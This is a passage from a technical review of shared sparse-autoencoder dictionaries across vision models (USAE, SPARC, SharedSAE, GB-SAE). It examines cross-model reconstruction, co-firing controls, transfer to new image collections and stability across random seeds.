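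Zhu and Luo (2026), in *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, later tested the USAE on ImageNet with a ViT, SigLIP and DINOv2 as a baseline for their own method, the GB-SAE. The USAE's average R² was 0.61 within a model and 0.20 across models, while an ordinary single-model SAE reached 0.71. By this measure, a code from another model recovers about a third of the variance that a model's own code does. Zhu and Luo had a competing method to promote, but their within-model figure is close to the original USAE result, so they probably didn't weaken the baseline.

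A positive cross-model R² doesn't guarantee that the same dictionary entries fire in both models. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (Dhimoila, Picard et al., 2026) separates two properties that researchers often conflate. *Translation* means that one model's code can reconstruct another's activations, and *concept consistency* means that the two models produce the same code for the same input. Each property would imply the other if every activation had only one possible code and the dictionary reconstructed it perfectly, but a dictionary with 6,144 directions in a space of at most 768 dimensions offers many codes for nearly the same activation. In the paper's tests, training for either property did not reliably produce the other. The USAE's loss rewards only translation, so co-firing is a separate check.

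Cross-model R² can also be misleading by itself. The appendix to *SPARC* reports a USAE refitted to ten image and text encoders. Its R² for E5, a text encoder applied to captions, barely changed with the model that supplied the code, ranging from 0.790 with DINOv2's code for the photograph to 0.794 with E5's own code for the caption. A photograph's features are unlikely to predict the caption's features as well as the caption itself does. A more plausible explanation is that the score mostly reflects something constant, such as the average caption embedding, although the stated formula should give no credit for that. Using the code of the wrong photograph would test this. If the score stayed at 0.79, the agreement would not depend on what the photograph shows.

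### Concepts peculiar to one model

A shared dictionary can still contain entries that fire almost entirely in one backbone. Thasarathan and colleagues looked for these among the low-entropy entries. The DINOv2 entries mostly concern space: lines converging on a vanishing point, scenes tilted to the left or right, objects at different depths, uphill slopes, the top faces of boxes and the brims of domes. SigLIP has one entry that fires on both the shape of a star and the printed word, another that fires on musical instruments and musical notes, and a third that fires on the letter C.

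These differences fit how the models were trained. DINOv2 learns by matching crops of images, which should favour features for viewpoint, while SigLIP learns from captions, which should favour links between images and words. All three models were examined on the same ImageNet photographs, so the choice of photographs cannot explain why only one model responds. Entries that are active in only one model also show that the USAE's loss doesn't make every entry common to all models.

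It is less certain that the other models really lack these concepts, given a problem found in language models. A crosscoder is a shared dictionary for several sets of activations, often taken from one model before and after it was trained to chat. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) found that when a standard measure seemed to divide such a dictionary cleanly into shared entries and entries belonging to one version only, the clean division was an artifact of the loss function. The artifact arose with a penalty on the total size of the code, and a variant of TopK was more robust, so the USAE may well avoid it. The right check would still be to search SigLIP's and the ViT's activations directly for, say, vanishing points, because an encoder may leave an entry inactive even though the information is there.

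### Comparison with separately trained dictionaries

To see which concepts also appear without shared training, Thasarathan and colleagues trained a separate SAE for each backbone and compared its directions with those of the USAE for the same backbone. They paired the two sets by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, using the Hungarian algorithm to find the best one-to-one pairing. They counted a pair as a match if its similarity was above 0.5.

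| Backbone | USAE entries with a match in the separate SAE | Average similarity for the 1,000 entries that co-fire most |
|---|---|---|
| SigLIP | 23% | 0.40 |
| DINOv2 | 26% | 0.65 |
| ViT | 38% | 0.52 |

The baseline used random vectors with the same mean and variance as each model's dictionary. None of these matched, so the overlap is real. It is also limited, because the share of entries with a match in all three separate SAEs cannot exceed 23%, the figure for SigLIP, and may be much lower.

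Thasarathan and colleagues see the unmatched majority as a sign that universal training discovers concepts that separate training misses. The loss could equally have created them. The mismatch could also come from instability in SAEs, since two SAEs trained on the same model from different random starting points also disagree on many entries. The overlap between two such SAEs is therefore the natural baseline. If it were also around 30%, the USAE's low overlap would be weak evidence about sharing. The entries that co-fire most tend to have closer counterparts in the separate dictionaries, so they are the best candidates for concepts that the method found rather than created.

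### How training can create a match

At test time, each of the USAE's encoders runs separately, so nothing forces concepts to co-fire across models. The method can influence co-firing only through training, which uses activations from the same patch of the same photograph in all three models.

Suppose the ViT has a distinct feature for dogs' muzzles, while SigLIP has only a general feature for dogs' heads. When a training step uses SigLIP's encoder, the resulting code also has to reproduce the ViT's muzzle feature. The encoder can at best activate the muzzle entry wherever SigLIP's own features predict a muzzle, which is on dogs' heads. The dictionary has then joined two different features because they occur together, but the entry will co-fire on many patches, help reconstruct both models' activations and look to a person like a shared muzzle concept.

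Muzzles and whole dogs' heads occur together in the ImageNet images used to train the dictionary, so a match that the method forces between the two features also depends on the dataset. A dictionary trained on photographs with many muzzles but few whole dogs' heads, such as close-ups from a veterinary clinic, would be less likely to join them.

Two results from Dhimoila and colleagues suggest that training for translation does not create most of the structure it aligns. In a synthetic experiment with known shared and source-specific factors, the training recovered the shared structure "without erasing private, domain-specific factors". On real embeddings, they could also align two dictionaries with only 1% of the data in matched pairs, as long as an additional training term made the two models' overall distributions match. Since so few pairs were enough, much of the correspondence was probably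 already present in the models. Some pairs are still necessary, because matching the distributions without any failed to align individual inputs.

### What happens when the method forces agreement

SPARC, the later method, builds agreement into the choice of entries. Its main experiments used DINOv2, CLIP's image encoder and CLIP's text encoder as the three sources, called streams. The streams supplied one vector per photograph or caption in Open Images, a large collection of labelled photographs. The dictionary has 8,192 entries, at most 64 of which fire at a time.

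Each stream's encoder gives every entry a score. An ordinary TopK dictionary would pick the 64 best entries separately for each stream. SPARC's Global TopK first adds the scores over the streams:

h = h₁ + h₂ + h₃

SPARC then selects the 64 entries with the highest totals, and all streams must use those entries. Each stream keeps its own scores for them, with negative scores set to zero. The loss has two parts. Self-reconstruction compares each stream with the reconstruction from its own code, and cross-reconstruction compares it with reconstructions from the other streams' codes.

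To check whether an entry has the same meaning in two streams, *SPARC* takes the 50 test photographs that activate it most in each stream and counts their labels. If a and b are the two lists of counts, the generalised Jaccard similarity is

J = Σ min(a, b) / Σ max(a, b)

where both sums run over the labels. If one stream's photographs have 40 labels of "cat" and 10 of "sofa", and the other's have 30 of "cat" and 20 of "dog", then J = 30 / (40 + 10 + 20) = 0.43.

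Switching each ingredient on and off gave these averages over all the entries:

| Dictionary | Shared selection | Cross-reconstruction | Entries active in all three streams | Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPARC | Yes | Yes | 84.4% | 0.80 |
| SPARC, shared selection only | Yes | No | 98.2% | 0.73 |
| SPARC, cross-reconstruction only | No | Yes | 43.6% | 0.26 |
| SPARC, neither | No | No | 85.7% | 0.17 |
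| USAE, refitted | No | Yes | 45.3% | 0.22 |

With neither ingredient, the three streams are separate dictionaries, and there is no reason to expect entries with the same number to match. Their score of 0.17 is therefore a practical floor, which presumably reflects labels common enough to appear in almost any set of photographs. Even here, 85.7% of entries are active in all three streams, so such activity is no evidence that an entry means the same thing in each.

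Shared selection alone raises the score from 0.17 to 0.73, although nothing in the loss then rewards agreement between the streams. The score rises because every stream has to draw its top 50 photographs from the same small pool. With 64 of 8,192 entries firing at a time, an average entry is selected on fewer than 1,000 of the 125,000 test photographs. For a rare entry selected on only 60, any two top-50 lists must share at least 40. If an entry's pool consists of photographs of buses, all the streams will appear to have a bus concept. But DINOv2's scores alone may have picked out the buses, and CLIP's direction for the entry may have merely learned the average of CLIP's features on those photographs.

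Most of the headline figure of 0.80 can thus be reached without any pressure towards shared meaning. In *SPARC*'s ablations, forcing agreement through Global TopK also made self-reconstruction slightly worse. Single entries in the full SPARC dictionary were also slightly worse at recognising labelled categories than entries in the three unconnected dictionaries.

Comparing the USAE's 0.22 with SPARC's much higher score is unfair to the USAE. The refitted USAE covered different models from the original, including a text encoder, and used whole-image vectors instead of patches. It captured only 11% of DINOv2's variance even from DINOv2's own code, compared with 77% in the original work, which suggests a poor fit. The average also seems to count a pair of streams as 0 when the entry never fires in one of them, and more than half of the USAE's entries are inactive in at least one stream. If so,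 its average over the pairs with both streams active would be about 0.38 and the floor about 0.18, which would be modest agreement but clearly more than none.

Zhu and Luo's measurements on ImageNet show the same trade-off with models closer to the original trio. SPARC's R² was 0.55 within a model and 0.41 across models, against the USAE's 0.61 and 0.20. However, SPARC's cross-model scores need careful interpretation when all the streams help select the entries. The ViT's scores then influence the selection, so a code nominally from SigLIP already contains information from the ViT. Reconstructing the ViT from that code isn't a clean test of the information SigLIP encodes.

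### Letting each model choose alone

The direct remedy is to measure a jointly trained dictionary while each model selects entries on its own. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) did this for four small language models from different families. SPARC's average share of explained variance fell from 0.732 with joint selection, in which all the models' scores count, to 0.613 with solo selection. Most of that loss came from Gemma-3, which dropped from 0.631 to 0.251.

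Ognev and colleagues also measured whether an entry's strength rises and falls together in different models. SPARC had the highest correlation under joint selection, but their own method, SharedSAE, had a higher correlation than SPARC under solo selection. They note that shared selection makes models co-fire "by construction", so the joint score partly measures the selection itself. They trace SPARC's drop largely to Gemma-3, which used only about a quarter of the dictionary under solo selection. Joint selection had hidden this disagreement by using only the part of the dictionary that all the models used.

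SharedSAE guards against this in two ways. It normalises each model's scores before adding them, so that a model with large scores cannot dominate the selection of entries. In half of the training steps, it also selects entries using only one randomly chosen model's scores. Under solo selection, its entries correlated across models 1.8 times as strongly as those of separately trained SAEs matched afterwards. Joint training therefore produces agreement that persists without forced selection. It is still unclear whether the matches already existed or the encoders learned to make them during joint training, for the same reason as in the muzzle example.

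The USAE always works in solo mode, which makes its co-firing figures more trustworthy than SPARC's, though they are lower. On the language models, its average R² was 0.76 within a model and 0.64 across models, so the method can evidently score much higher than the 0.20 that Zhu and Luo measured in vision. The four language models may have more in common than a classifier, a caption matcher and DINOv2, because all four learned to predict text. Even among the language models, the inputs that most strongly activated a USAE entry overlapped across models only for frequently used entries.

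### Controls that would separate found from forced agreement

Thasarathan and colleagues report only one baseline for the USAE, the random vectors in the comparison with separate SAEs. They report none for entropy, co-firing or cross-model R², though mismatched images would easily provide one.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* provides the recipe. It shuffles which input in one model goes with which input in the other, recomputes the similarity score many times, and finds the threshold τ that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed. For a score s with a maximum of 1, the corrected score is

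s′ = max((s − τ) / (1 − τ), 0)

If an entry for blue sky co-fires 60% of the time on matched photographs, and the threshold from shuffled photographs is 20%, its corrected score is 0.5. In that paper, the correction cut the correlation between language models' ability and their linear CKA with vision models from 0.86 to 0.45.

For patches, the shuffle should swap whole photographs and keep each patch in its original position. Patches from the same photograph are not independent, and according to the paper, grouped data need restricted shuffles of this kind. Keeping the positions also means that agreement due only to layout, such as sky at the top of the frame, counts as chance.

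Shuffling at test time removes chance agreement but doesn't change how the dictionary was trained. To find out how much agreement the loss can create, one would have to train a new USAE on mismatched pairs, so that SigLIP's activations for one photograph have to predict the ViT's for another. The size, sparsity and loss would be the same, but there would be no patch-by-patch correspondence to learn. If 1,000 entries still had an entropy of 1, the peak at that value would not be evidence of universality. A subtler test would pair different photographs of the same ImageNet class. Any agreement that remained would require only that the models respond to the class, which is what a sceptic about ImageNet would predict for dog faces and bottle caps.

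Fitting the dictionary to backbones with random weights would show how much agreement the photographs and the architecture produce without any training. Random networks can still pass on brightness and colour, so entries such as yellow and blue might co-fire in them too. If they did, agreement between trained models on those entries would be weak evidence of what the models had learned, from ImageNet or anything else.

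## Tests on held-out images, new datasets and unseen models

Another way to test a shared dictionary is to apply it, unchanged, to images that were not used to fit it. If an entry for snouts depends on quirks of the ImageNet photographs used to fit the dictionary, it should work less well on other images. The easiest test uses ImageNet's own validation photographs. Harder tests use other photo collections, classes missing from the dictionary's training images, or other kinds of images, such as drawings and medical scans. Another variant keeps the same images but uses a new backbone.

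### New photographs of the same classes

The validation set contains new photographs of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, gathered in the same way as the training photographs. A good score on it rules out memorisation, meaning that the dictionary works only on the photographs it was fitted to. Memorisation was already unlikely for the USAE, because its 6,144 entries had to represent about 250 million image patches. A good score is consistent with all five explanations of a shared concept.

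ImageNet-V2 is a slightly harder test, with 10,000 newer Flickr photographs and the same class list. Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, fitted separate SAEs to the ImageNet activations of DINOv2, CLIP and a ResNet. For each model, they trained one linear classifier on the SAE's codes and another on the backbone's original activations. From the validation set to ImageNet-V2, DINOv2's accuracy fell by 8.2 points without the SAE and 8.4 with it. The drops were 9.5 and 9.3 points for CLIP, and 11.5 and 11.9 for the ResNet. Accuracy therefore fell on the newer photographs even without the SAEs, which added at most 0.4 points to the drop.

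### A different photo collection

Open Images is a bigger step, because its makers did not start from ImageNet's class list. Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini (2026), in *Beyond the Hard Budget*, fitted dictionaries of 8,192 entries to ImageNet and to Open Images, and tested each dictionary on both. They did this separately for CLIP, for SigLIP 2 (a newer version of SigLIP) and for a supervised ViT, using one activation per image. With 32 entries active at a time, the ordinary TopK SAEs had these R² scores:

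| Backbone | ImageNet dictionary on ImageNet | ImageNet dictionary on Open Images | Open Images dictionary on Open Images | Open Images dictionary on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.775 | 0.694 | 0.700 | 0.670 |
| SigLIP 2 | 0.774 | 0.668 | 0.685 | 0.628 |
| ViT | 0.776 | 0.632 | 0.659 | 0.678 |

CLIP's ImageNet dictionary falls from 0.775 to 0.694 on Open Images, which looks like a moderate failure to transfer. But a dictionary fitted to Open Images itself reaches only 0.700 there. Any fall of this kind has two parts:

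fall = (home score − refitted score) + (refitted score − transferred score)

The home score is a dictionary's R² on the collection it was fitted to. The transferred score is the same dictionary's R² on the new collection, and the refitted score is the R² there of a dictionary fitted to the new collection. The drop from home to refitted measures how much harder the new images are to reconstruct, and the drop from refitted to transferred measures the loss from training the dictionary on the old images. For CLIP, these drops are 0.075 and 0.006, which add up to the total fall of 0.081. They are 0.089 and 0.017 for SigLIP 2, and 0.117 and 0.027 for the ViT. So at least four fifths of each fall would have occurred even with a dictionary fitted to the new images. With 128 active entries, the ImageNet dictionaries for CLIP and SigLIP 2 did slightly better on Open Images than the dictionaries fitted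 to it.

Transfer in the other direction was worse, with the Open Images dictionaries scoring 0.10 to 0.15 below the ImageNet ones on ImageNet. One possible reason is that ImageNet's many narrow classes, such as dog breeds, need entries that a dictionary is unlikely to learn from Open Images. Another is that Jacquier and colleagues had fewer training images from Open Images, 507,000 compared with about 1.28 million from ImageNet.

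They also measured monosemanticity, which is high when the images that activate an entry resemble one another in the backbone's representation. On Open Images, the average for CLIP was 0.464 with the ImageNet dictionary and 0.416 with the one fitted to Open Images. The ImageNet entries were therefore still activated by coherent groups of images in the new collection.

These results count against the view that a dictionary fitted to ImageNet describes only ImageNet. But each dictionary covers one model, so the results don't test whether models share concepts. Open Images also comes from Flickr, and both collections consist of pictures that people chose to post. And because R² is an average, several hundred entries for dog breeds could be useless on Open Images without lowering the score, as long as other entries compensated.

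### Textures and faces

Thasarathan and colleagues tested the USAE itself on two collections further from ImageNet. DTD contains close-up photographs of textures, and CelebA contains photographs of celebrities' faces. The dictionary stayed as it was after fitting on ImageNet. The percentages show the change in R² relative to ImageNet:

| Backbone | R² on ImageNet | R² on DTD | R² on CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
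| SigLIP | 0.61 | 0.54 (−11%) | 0.52 (−15%) |
| DINOv2 | 0.77 | 0.69 (−10%) | 0.75 (−3%) |
| ViT | 0.59 | 0.46 (−22%) | 0.45 (−24%) |

They regard this as "strong evidence of generalization". The dictionary clearly does better on both collections than predicting the average activation would. Its scores are harder to judge beyond that, because nobody fitted a comparison dictionary to DTD or CelebA. They may have fallen mostly because the new images are harder to reconstruct, as happened on Open Images, or mostly because the dictionary has gaps.

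R² can fall because the error rises or because the activations vary less, and the published errors partly show which happened. SigLIP's mean squared error was about the same on ImageNet (0.39) and the DTD textures (0.38), so its R² fell on DTD only because its activations vary less there. The ViT's error rose from 0.41 on ImageNet to 0.56 on textures and 0.69 on faces.

The ViT, which learned from ImageNet's photographs and labels, has the largest relative fall in R² on both collections. ImageNet training may have left it with features suited mainly to ImageNet, as a sceptic would expect, but three models are too few to establish the cause. The ViT also differs from the other two in its training objective and in the number of images it learned from, and a random order would put it last one time in three. The falls don't follow exposure to ImageNet either, since SigLIP had the least exposure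 but DINOv2 has the smallest fall on both collections. DINOv2 has an advantage on DTD's textures because its training images included web pictures chosen for their resemblance to them. Even so, its error on DTD rose by 37%, the same as the ViT's, so the ViT's last place there depends on the choice of measure.

The supervised ViT also had the largest fall in Jacquier and colleagues' experiment, and a dictionary fitted to Open Images recovered less than a fifth of that fall. If the USAE's ViT behaves similarly, most of its fall is due to the backbone or the images, not the dictionary. Testing whether ImageNet is responsible would require backbones that differ only in their training images.

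These scores almost certainly measure reconstruction within each model. Thasarathan and colleagues give one number per backbone and do not state whether the code came from that backbone or another, but their ImageNet figures are far above the cross-model average of 0.20 that Zhu and Luo measured. If so, the scores show that SigLIP's code for a celebrity's face can rebuild SigLIP's own activations, but not that the same code can rebuild the ViT's, and three unconnected dictionaries could pass such a test.

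The evidence about sharing comes from the firing patterns, and Thasarathan and colleagues report the same broad trends on both collections as on ImageNet. These include the correlation between co-firing and importance, which is as weak a sign of universality here as on ImageNet. However, few entries had very low entropy on ImageNet, while on DTD the entropy distribution has a third peak, made up of entries that fire in only one model. Some concepts that the models seem to share on ImageNet may therefore not be shared on textures. The peak may also be an effect of small numbers, because an entry that fires on a single texture patch in a single model has an entropy of 0, and a narrow collection probably leaves many entries with only a few firings.

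One dictionary entry fires on sunglasses in both ImageNet and CelebA. Another fires on the lower jaws of animals in ImageNet and on human jaws in CelebA. A checkerboard entry responds to tiles in DTD, and its strongest ImageNet examples include sudoku grids and crosswords. A stripe entry responds to whole zebras in ImageNet and to close-ups of their coats in DTD.

The jaw entry is the most informative of these because it seemed to be about animals on ImageNet but turned out to be broader. However, many ImageNet photographs contain people, so the dictionary could have learned about human jaws from them. The entries for sunglasses, zebras and crossword puzzles show that a concept can keep its meaning in a new collection, but all three are ImageNet classes, so a dictionary trained on ImageNet would be likely to include them.

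### Why a pass leaves the backbones' training in doubt

All of these tests use the same backbones, with the same weights, as the original work. If the ViT has a muzzle detector only because ImageNet has so many dog breeds, that detector will still work on photographs from another collection, and a dictionary entry that relies on it will still fire on muzzles. Similarly, ImageNet models' detectors for Chinese watermarks respond to the characters whatever the picture shows.

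So two quite different hypotheses both predict a pass. Some invented numbers show how little a pass then does to separate them. Suppose that an entry has three possible origins, each equally likely before the test, and that entries of each kind pass a test on CelebA with the probabilities below. Bayes' rule gives the last two columns:

| Origin of the entry (all numbers invented) | Probability before the test | Probability of a pass | Probability after a pass | Probability after a failure |
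|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structure of the visual world | 33% | 0.90 | 44% | 11% |
| The backbones' training images | 33% | 0.85 | 41% | 16% |
| A quirk of the dictionary-training images | 33% | 0.30 | 15% | 74% |

The likelihood ratio between the first two origins is 0.90 / 0.85, or about 1.06, so a pass barely changes their relative odds. Between the first and the third it is 3. A pass is therefore good evidence that the dictionary isn't an accident of the images it was fitted to, but almost no evidence that its concepts are independent of the backbones' training data. Passes on ten more collections wouldn't help much if the first two origins predicted each one about equally well. Even if the ten results were independent, a ratio of 1.06 for each would give a combined ratio of only 1.06¹⁰, or about 1.8.

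A failure would be more informative in this example, but it could still have several causes. The new images may not contain what the entry detects. They may contain it in a form that the backbone can't recognise. Or the backbone may recognise it but represent it in a direction that the dictionary lacks. Only the last is a fault of the dictionary, and refitting the dictionary to the new images would reveal it.

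### Leaving a class out

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran a more targeted test in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*. They removed one class, the tench (a freshwater fish), from the images used to train the dictionary, then looked for it in the dictionary. The images came from Imagenette, a subset of ten ImageNet classes, and the activations from DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2. For each class, they searched for the combination of entries that, by firing together, best picked out its photographs. They scored each combination by F1, which combines the share of selected photographs that belong to the class with the share of the class's photographs selected, and has a maximum of 1.

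When the dictionary's training images included tench photographs, a single entry of a TopK SAE identified tench with an F1 of 0.98. Without those photographs, the best combination of entries reached 0.80. For a ReLU SAE, in which any number of entries can be active, F1 fell from 0.87 to 0.74. At the lower score, 94% of the photographs selected were tench, but 39% of the tench photographs were missed. Scores for the other nine classes barely changed.

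Whether tench had its own entry therefore depended on the images used to train the dictionary. DINOv3 was the same in both cases, and a linear classifier on its activations separated tench from the other classes almost perfectly. So a concept's absence from a dictionary is poor evidence that the backbone lacks it. Likewise, if the USAE has no entry for handwriting, for example, the likely reason is that ImageNet contains little of it.

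Zhang and colleagues see the remaining 0.80 as a sign that a dictionary can describe an unfamiliar concept by combining familiar ones. This is plausible, but they used labelled tench photographs to choose the combination, and someone browsing the dictionary without those labels would probably not find tench in it. The result is also optimistic because tench was the easiest class to separate in DINOv3's activations. However, the test was severe in another respect, because the only other animal in Imagenette is a dog, while an ImageNet dictionary without tench could still draw on many other fish.

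One could test a shared dictionary by removing every image of fish from its training data, refitting the USAE, and checking whether any entries still co-fire on fish in all three backbones. If they did, the match could not come from fish in the dictionary's training images, though it could still come from the images used to train the backbones.

### Drawings, satellite images and medical scans

Sketches and paintings keep ImageNet's subjects but change how they look. Olson and colleagues applied their ImageNet-fitted SAEs to ImageNet-Sketch, which has 50,000 pencil sketches, and to ImageNet-R, which has 30,000 artistic renditions such as paintings, cartoons and sculptures. Because they also classified the original activations, their experiment separates what the SAE lost from what the backbone never had. Accuracy in percent was:

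| Backbone | Sketches, original activations | Sketches, SAE codes | Renditions, original activations | Renditions, SAE codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 62.2 | 63.4 | 75.2 | 66.3 |
| CLIP | 53.5 | 53.8 | 57.5 | 55.8 |
| ResNet | 28.8 | 25.4 | 27.3 | 23.2 |

Olson and colleagues conclude that SAE features improve generalisation to new kinds of images. The results on sketches slightly support this for DINOv2 and CLIP, but the results on renditions do not. DINOv2's activations contain information about paintings and cartoons that its ImageNet dictionary loses, which lowers its score by almost nine points. This loss would be expected if the images used to train a dictionary limit which of a model's distinctions the dictionary represents.

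The ResNet did worse with its SAE on every dataset. Olson and colleagues suspect that its features generalise poorly because it learned from ImageNet alone. This resembles the USAE's result for the ViT and has the same weakness. The ResNet is also the only convolutional network of the three, and it lost 1.9 points even on ImageNet's validation photographs.

An experiment with satellite images shows how to tell a faulty dictionary from a limited backbone. Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Interpretability*, used SAEs to adjust CLIP's activations. Their method strengthens the entries that fire on an image, adds the resulting change to the activation, and lets CLIP classify the image by comparing it with class names. If the dictionary reconstructs the activation badly, the change points in the wrong direction and can lower accuracy. They fitted one general dictionary to three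 collections: CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, which consist of very small pictures, and CUB-200, which consists of bird photographs. They applied it to six other collections, and also fitted a separate dictionary to each of those. The last column gives the share of images whose reconstruction error fell below the 95th percentile of the errors on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet:

| Collection | CLIP alone (%) | With the general dictionary (%) | With the collection's own dictionary (%) | Images with ordinary reconstruction error |
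|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 24.9 | 18.6 | 27.7 | 0% |
| SUN (scenes) | 51.8 | 45.8 | 54.8 | 0.5% |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 31.6 | 30.8 | 34.7 | 63% |
| Flower102 | 63.7 | 64.1 | 64.8 | 1.3% |
| Food101 | 80.7 | 81.1 | 81.2 | 0.02% |
| Caltech101 (objects) | 78.5 | 79.7 | 81.0 | 5.5% |

The general dictionary lowered accuracy on aircraft, scenes and satellite images. Dictionaries fitted to those same collections raised it without any change to CLIP. CLIP therefore already encoded the relevant information, but the general dictionary failed to capture it.

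The last column shows that how much images look like the dictionary-training images can be a poor guide to how well the dictionary reconstructs them. Satellite images look less like the training images than photographs of aircraft do, yet the dictionary reconstructed far more of them normally. This is probably because of resolution, since EuroSAT's images are about as small as Tiny-ImageNet's and look similarly blurred once enlarged. The general dictionary reconstructed CUB-200's birds worse than a constant average would, even though CUB-200 was among its training collections. CUB-200 was by far the smallest of the three, and a collection that contributes few images to the total error may get few dictionary entries of its own.

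*Improving Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention* (2026) reports a more favourable result. It replaced CLIP's intermediate activations with reconstructions that used only the top 10 or 50 concepts. CLIP then classified EuroSAT's satellite images and DTD's textures better than it did without an SAE. The paper presents this as evidence that the concepts generalise. Alternatively, dropping most of the concepts may have removed distracting information, which could raise accuracy even if the remaining concepts described satellite images crudely.

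For medical images, researchers have tended to fit new dictionaries instead of transferring old ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (2026), the dictionary for DINOv3, a general-purpose vision model, had three separate entries for CT scans of the abdomen. The dictionary for BiomedParse, a specialist medical model, had no abdomen-specific entry that separated CT from MRI. DINOv3 can evidently make fine distinctions among scans, but a dictionary fitted to ImageNet would be unlikely to have entries for them.

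All of this work on drawings, satellite images and scans concerns dictionaries for single models. There appears to be no published test of a shared dictionary on such images. A basic test could run the existing USAE, without new training, on EuroSAT or ImageNet-Sketch and count how often its entries co-fire, with shuffled images as a control. Sketches would be especially useful because they contain snouts and bottle caps but lack the colours, textures and lighting of photographs. If the snout entry still co-fired on pencil drawings of dogs, this would be unlikely to come from a shared response to fur or to the background of dog photographs.

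### A backbone that the dictionary has not seen

The loss used to train a shared dictionary can create matches between the models it covers, so it helps to test the dictionary on a model left out of training. Zhu and Luo did this with CLIP, using the GB-SAE, which has a different design from the USAE.

The models in a USAE share only the numbering of the entries. The GB-SAE has one encoder and one shared dictionary for all the models, plus a private dictionary for each. A fixed random projection first brings every model's activations to 768 dimensions. The encoder then produces a code z with at most 32 active entries out of 6,144, and a gate g divides each entry between the two dictionaries:

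â = (g ⊙ z)D_shared + ((1 − g) ⊙ z)D_private

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The gate holds one learned number between 0 and 1 for each entry, and these numbers don't change across models or images. An entry uses the shared dictionary when its gate value is near 1 and the model's private dictionary when it is near 0.

The loss has four terms. The first penalises errors in the full reconstruction. The second penalises errors when only the shared dictionary is used, which stops the private dictionaries from doing most of the reconstruction. The third encourages the same shared entries to activate with similar strength across models on the same patch. The fourth pushes each gate towards 0 or 1. Unlike the USAE's loss, this one directly optimises for agreement between the models on which entries fire.

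On ImageNet's validation photographs, the shared dictionary alone reached an average R² of about 0.54 for the ViT, SigLIP and DINOv2. Adding the private dictionaries raised it to 0.60. In a version with a fourth backbone, Zhu and Luo rebuilt 5,000 validation photographs from the shared dictionary and searched for each one among another model's reconstructions. The right photograph came first 3% of the time, compared with about 0.02% by chance, and was in the top 50 21% of the time, compared with about 1% by chance. The shared codes therefore carry some information about the same photograph in different models, but not enough to identify it reliably.

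For the CLIP test, Zhu and Luo froze the encoder, the gate and the shared dictionary. They replaced the random projection with a linear adapter trained on CLIP's activations and trained a new private dictionary for CLIP. Training settled within four or five epochs. The shared dictionary alone then reached an R² of 0.48 or 0.50, depending on how much weight the loss gave it. That is only slightly below the 0.52 to 0.59 for the three original backbones.

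If the shared directions were an artificial compromise among the original three models, a fourth would probably have done worse. But the test has three weaknesses. The original fitting and the adapter both used only ImageNet images. CLIP is also an easy test, because it learned from web images and captions, much as SigLIP did. And the result is a reconstruction score, which doesn't measure whether an entry that means "cloud" in the other models also fires on clouds in CLIP.

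The adapter is a bigger problem. It is trained to make CLIP's activations fit the frozen dictionary, and it can rotate and stretch them to do so. The full reconstruction, which includes the private dictionary, reached an R² of 0.83 for CLIP, far above the 0.60 for the models that the GB-SAE was built for. This may be because the score was computed on the adapter's output and not on CLIP's original activations. In that case, the adapter could raise the score by passing on only what the dictionaries reproduce well. Zhu and Luo don't make clear which activations were scored. The private dictionary also adds much more to the R² for CLIP, at least 0.33 compared with about 0.06 for the original backbones.

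The obvious control is to repeat the test with a random dictionary and a newly trained adapter. Zhu and Luo report no such control for CLIP. They used a dictionary of random directions only in a different experiment, on how well the concepts explain a classifier's predictions. A rough calculation gives an R² of about 0.26 for activations with no structure, spread evenly over 768 dimensions, if an encoder keeps the 32 of 6,144 random directions that best match each activation. Real activations vary mostly along a limited number of directions, which a trained adapter might exploit to score higher. The shared dictionary's R² of 0.48 to 0.50 would be good evidence of reusable concepts if the random control scored 0.26, but almost none if it scored 0.45.

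## Refitting the dictionary with other images, other seeds and untrained networks

The tests above apply a finished dictionary to new images or to a new model, so they cannot show which entries the dictionary would have had if it had been fitted to other photographs. To find out, one has to fit a second dictionary from scratch to other photographs, keeping the backbone frozen, and compare the two. A difference between them is evidence that the photographs matter only if dictionaries fitted to the same photographs agree with each other, which they often don't.

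### Two runs on the same data

An SAE starts from random weights, which depend on a number called the seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) fitted two SAEs with 32,768 entries each to one layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model. They trained both on the same 8 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) in the same order, changing only the seed. They then paired the two SAEs' entries one-to-one with the Hungarian algorithm, once by decoder direction and once by encoder direction. They counted an entry as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

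Only 42% of the entries met this standard. For a dictionary of 131,000 entries on a larger model, Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. With nine seeds on Pythia, about 35% of a run's entries had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Many of these unmatched entries had clear and accurate descriptions, so an entry can be easy to describe and still appear in only one run. Larger dictionaries and more active entries per token lowered the overlap between runs, while longer training raised it.

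Some entries are much less stable than others. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, fitted 96 SAEs with different seeds to a layer of the language model GPT-2. For each entry in one run, they counted how many of the other runs had a matching decoder direction, defined as one with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. On average, an entry had a match in about 75% of the other runs, but most entries had one in either nearly every run or almost none. The unstable entries fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones, and removing them worsened reconstruction only slightly. Together, however, the unstable directions in each run covered much the same subspace as those in other runs, so the runs seem to divide up that subspace in different ways.

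If vision dictionaries behave similarly, rarely active entries, perhaps including bolts and bottle caps, are the most likely to disappear when the dictionary is refitted with a new seed. These entries also look the most like products of ImageNet. Their absence from a dictionary fitted to other images would therefore be weak evidence that ImageNet produced them.

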